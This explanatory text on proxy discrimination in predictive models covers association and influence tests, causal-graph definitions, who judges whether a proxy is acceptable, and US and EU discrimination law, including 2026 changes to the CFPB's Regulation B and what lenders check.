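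Weerts and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a hiring model that uses the vocabulary in application letters. Suppose education improves people's vocabulary and makes them less likely to be religious. The model would then disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary would be useful because it reflects education rather than religion. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination, although it could still be unlawful for other reasons.

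The two-part test can't make this distinction. Suppose a car insurer knows whether drivers work part-time but not their sex. The table shows two possible worlds. In the first, women have fewer accidents and working hours make no difference. In the second, part-time workers have fewer accidents and sex makes no difference.

| Drivers | Share of all drivers | Chance of a claim if only sex matters | Chance of a claim if only hours matter |
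|---|---|---|---|
| Women, part-time | 30% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Women, full-time | 20% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Men, part-time | 10% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Men, full-time | 40% | 20% | 16.7% |

In both worlds, 12.5 percent of part-time workers and 16.7 percent of full-time workers make a claim, so the insurer builds the same model. The two-part test uses only the model and the drivers' hours and sexes, which are also the same in both worlds, so it gives the same scores, an association of 0.07 and an influence of 0.48. But only the first world has proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it.

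An auditor needs the claims records to tell the two worlds apart, because part-time and full-time workers of the same sex have the same risk only in the first. The insurance measures described earlier make a similar comparison to check whether the protected attribute's effect on costs is attributed to another input.

Sharma objects to a related definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a variable is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with a group. Under that definition, the same variable could be a proxy in one model but not in another. This is inconvenient for a lender that wants to approve one list of inputs for all its models, but it makes sense for judging a particular decision. For instance, the locker room would be irrelevant to a loan application, so a lender that found it useful would probably be using it as a sign of sex.

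### Influence in a model and causes in the world

Influence shows what happens when an auditor changes a value inside the model, but not what would have happened if the person's life had been different. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that screens applicants for programming jobs. The model gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject.

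Suppose the model awards 10 points per year of experience and ignores the degree. Suppose also that studying computer science gives a person three extra years of experience. If the auditor changes the degree on an application from history to computer science, the score stays the same, so the degree has no influence on the model. But if the applicant had actually studied computer science, the score would have been 30 points higher. If fewer women than men study computer science, that difference affects their scores even though the model doesn't use the degree. The two-part test could still flag years of experience, but only if experience were closely associated with sex.

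The reverse can also happen when the effects of two inputs cancel, as in some linear regressions. Changing one input alone changes the output, but the output would stay the same if a real change to that input also shifted the other.

Influence also doesn't show whether a variable affects the outcome the model predicts. A credit model may respond to an applicant's first name, but changing that name wouldn't make the applicant more likely to repay a loan.

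### Definitions based on a causal graph

Kilbertus and colleagues define discrimination in terms of causes in the world. They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first may directly affect the second. In the graph for Berkeley's admissions, gender has one arrow to the admission decision and another to the applicant's choice of department, which in turn has an arrow to the decision.

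They then give three definitions:

- **Unresolved discrimination:** a chain of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable, an accepted effect such as the choice of department.
- **Potential proxy discrimination:** a chain of arrows from the attribute to the decision passes through a variable that we have labelled a proxy.
- **Proxy discrimination:** setting the proxy to different values changes the distribution of decisions.

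In symbols, a model R has no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for all values p and p′,

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

Here "do" means that we set P ourselves and let everything it affects respond, whereas in the two-part test the auditor holds everything else fixed.

The first definition treats every effect of the attribute as suspect unless someone has excused it. The other two allow every effect unless it passes through a chosen proxy. This second approach can be very permissive. Suppose a proxy P and another input X follow these rules:

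P = A + noise

X = A + 2P + other noise

where A is the protected attribute. If the model predicts X − 2P, the effect of P cancels, so there is no proxy discrimination based on P. But the prediction equals A plus the other noise. If that noise varies as much as A does, the prediction's squared correlation with A is 0.5. The test for linear regression would flag the whole model at any association threshold up to 0.5. Kilbertus and colleagues would need to label X as a proxy too, or use their first definition, to object to it.

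A causal graph adds information that data alone can't supply. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in general, no criterion based only on the observed attribute, features, outcomes and predictions can determine whether a model has unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two graphs that can produce identical data, although only one contains an unexcused path. The two-part test changes values inside the model, but it measures association from observed data alone, so it can't show whether race affected a variable, something else affected both, or the link is a coincidence of the population.

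The drawback is that someone has to draw the graph, and people may disagree about the arrows. They may also disagree about which influences to excuse. For example, a critic who believed that Berkeley had steered women towards the most competitive departments would not accept department as a resolving variable, and the same admissions rule would then count as discriminatory.

It is also unclear what it would mean to change someone's race or gender while leaving the rest of their life unchanged. Kilbertus and colleagues partly avoid this problem by intervening on proxies such as names, which people can change. Weerts and colleagues report the deeper objection that race consists largely of how society treats people, so treating it as a switch misrepresents it. Defenders of causal analysis reply that it at least requires auditors to state what they think caused the unfavourable treatment.

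Requiring a proxy to be an effect of the attribute can also exclude obvious proxies. Tschantz describes an employer that wants workers with low healthcare costs and therefore requires them to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both low costs and willingness to do this work, and neither causes the other. Willingness is still a useful proxy for low costs, and the two-part test could detect it.

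### Who decides whether a proxy is acceptable

Datta and colleagues leave decisions about acceptability outside their test. Their repair algorithm sends each witness to what they call a normative judgment oracle, which decides whether that use of the proxy is appropriate. In computer science, an oracle is a source of answers that an algorithm uses without specifying how they are produced. Here it would be a person or a committee, such as a company's compliance staff.

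Dividing the work this way is reasonable because the same computation can be harmless in one setting and objectionable in another. A pharmacy might detect pregnancy to warn customers about unsafe drugs, while a retailer might detect it to choose advertisements. Both programs could contain the same step with the same scores for association and influence, so a formula that used only those scores would give both the same result.

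The division also gives the judge something specific to evaluate. When the search found that a model used study time to predict students' grades, a teacher could consider whether study time was relevant without understanding decision trees. A report that the model's predictions were correlated with drinking would have been much less useful. Yeom and colleagues allow an exemption for justified inputs in linear regression, which requires the same kind of judgement before the search instead of after it.

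The main objection is that the technical part already contains judgements. The oracle reviews only the steps that pass both thresholds, and an association threshold of 0.5 can exclude even a step that correctly predicts the sensitive attribute for 90 percent of people. By choosing that threshold, the auditor would have decided in advance that such a step was acceptable.

The choice of attribute matters just as much. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that demographic categories reduce complicated social facts to a few labels, which are themselves products of society. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 belong to a broad ethnic category, and 20 of them belong to one community within it. A step that picks out exactly those 20 people has an association of 1 with membership of the community, but only 0.13 with the broad category. An auditor whose data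 record only the broad category could therefore miss a perfect proxy for membership of the community.

The auditor also has to choose a population, and whether a hiring model uses a proxy can depend on that choice. Tschantz imagines a variable that is unrelated to a protected attribute in the world as a whole, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. The company that sells the model and the applicants the model rejects may prefer different answers.

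The division of labour is still defensible, but these objections mean that an auditor shouldn't present the list of witnesses as a neutral finding. The auditor could report the witnesses found at each of several thresholds, and let the people who judge them help choose the attributes and the population. A company that acts as the oracle for its own model has an interest in finding the witnesses acceptable.

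### Proxies in discrimination law

US and EU law both distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Treating someone worse because of a protected attribute is called disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in the EU. Applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others is called disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in the EU, and a defendant can usually justify it by showing a good enough reason for the rule.

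| Legal theory | What the claimant has to show | What a witness leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Intent, or explicit use of the attribute | Why the model contains the proxy |
| US disparate impact | A practice with a disproportionate effect and no adequate justification | The size of the effect and the justification |
| EU direct discrimination by proxy | A criterion inextricably linked to the attribute, which led to worse treatment | Whether the link is close enough, and whether the claimant was worse off |
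| EU indirect discrimination | A neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage without justification | The disadvantage and the justification |

Of these theories, direct discrimination in the EU is the closest to the two-part test, though it does not match it exactly. The American rules on credit have recently moved further from the test.

### US credit rules in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, had included an "effects test" that allowed claims of disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that removed the effects test and added a statement that the Act does not provide for one.

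The CFPB reasons that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact under laws whose wording refers to the effects of an action, and that this Act has no such wording. It also worries that lenders, to avoid liability, would consider race when designing their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Many opponents cited a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and some argued that disparate impact had become more important as lenders adopted artificial intelligence. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this Act covers disparate impact.

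The new rule does cover proxies, but narrowly. Its official commentary prohibits neutral criteria only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of protected characteristics. This reflects an older meaning of proxy discrimination. In redlining, for example, lenders refused to serve certain neighbourhoods because of who lived there. They chose the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

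A learning algorithm can build a proxy without anyone intending it. The two-part test would detect that proxy, but detecting it would not establish a violation under the new commentary. The position is less clear if a lender learns about the proxy from an audit and keeps using the model. A lawyer could use the audit report to argue that the lender intended to disadvantage people with the proxy, although knowing about a proxy is not the same as having that intention.

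The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable. The summary also notes that the bureau had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on October 29 to challenge the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their case as the second against the rule.

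Other laws still allow disparate impact claims. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows them, including against mortgage lenders. So if a mortgage model and a credit card model contained the same unintended proxy, only the mortgage lender could face a federal disparate impact claim. The Court has also long allowed these claims in employment. But an April 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever possible, so private claimants and states may have to do more of the enforcement.

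Fourteen state attorneys general disagree with the federal government. On September 17, 2026, they issued guidance saying that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rule since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop it (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*), arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

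### Direct discrimination by proxy in the EU

Direct discrimination under EU law doesn't require intent. Weerts and colleagues argue that a model can discriminate directly through a proxy if it contains a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic and applying that criterion leads to worse treatment. They call these conditions proxy capacity and proxy use, following Tschantz.

This is close to the two-part test, but courts assess the link differently. The EU's Court of Justice has treated pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex. If half of a population is female and 4 percent of women are pregnant, the association between pregnancy and sex is only 0.02 on the entropy measure, because most women aren't pregnant. An auditor who relied on this measure would dismiss pregnancy as a proxy. A one-way measure would catch it, since almost everyone who is pregnant is female.

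A strong statistical link may not be enough either. Weerts and colleagues found that all 23 people in the Adult census data who were born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. They doubt that a court would call this an inextricable link, partly because the group is so small and partly because the Court of Justice has held that country of birth does not by itself determine ethnic origin. They conclude from the cases that courts look for a deterministic relationship, in which the criterion would not have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic. For example, a same-sex couple in a country that prohibits same-sex marriage could say that they would be married but for their sexual orientation.

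Courts have not drawn the boundary consistently. In a 2021 case about religious symbols at work, the Court of Justice held that banning all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not direct discrimination, but that banning only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require them. Yet a person might also wear a large sign for political reasons, so the link to religion was imperfect.

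Witnesses from inside a model often combine several inputs, and it is also uncertain how complicated a combination courts will accept. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that once admitted only boys, where having attended reveals a person's sex only if the person is also above a certain age. They expect courts to accept some combinations like this.

Proxy use requires that the criterion had a significant influence on the result, but it need not have been the main cause. Claimants are most likely to succeed if they can show that the proxy made their own result worse. The average influence an auditor measures is therefore less relevant than how overwriting the proxy changes the claimant's result.

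Even then, showing that changing the proxy changes the result may not be enough to establish discrimination. In a British case that Weerts and colleagues discuss, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that the reason was the end of the relationship and that her sex was only part of the background. A court may still ask whether a step in a model was the reason for the treatment, even after an intervention shows that the decision depends on that step.

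If a claimant establishes direct discrimination, the defendant usually can't justify it. In 2011, the Court of Justice ruled against the use of gender in setting insurance premiums, even though gender helps predict claims. An insurer that used a proxy inextricably linked to gender would therefore gain little by showing that the proxy made its model more accurate. If the proxy were less closely linked to gender, the insurer could try to justify it under the rules on indirect discrimination.

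### What lenders check

There is little sign that regulators ask for tests of a model's internal steps. Regulation B's commentary requires lenders to revalidate credit scoring systems often enough to show that they still predict risk, and it bars those systems from using any prohibited characteristic except age as a variable. It says that credit scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid problems of disparate treatment, but it doesn't mention proxies that a model builds from other variables. Sharma cites interviews in which practitioners complained that regulators had given them no metrics or concrete guidance for finding proxies.

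Lenders instead review the inputs. Some lenders sort variables into green, yellow and red lists by how risky they seem, but there is no standard threshold.

Lenders also compare outcomes using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 40 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.8. A low ratio can prompt a search for a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap in approval rates. Some argue that a lender may reject the alternative if it is less accurate. A masked model would have a ratio of 1, so the ratio would not prompt a search for an alternative.

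These comparisons require estimating applicants' race, which lenders confusingly call "proxy analysis". Several industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that they could continue doing it under the new rule, because other federal and state laws still impose liability for disparate impact.

A lender may also have reasons not to look for proxies. Andrus and Villeneuve note that a company that discovers discrimination without a plan to fix it exposes itself to legal liability. A recorded witness would be especially awkward for the lender because it identifies the exact part of the model that tracks the protected attribute.
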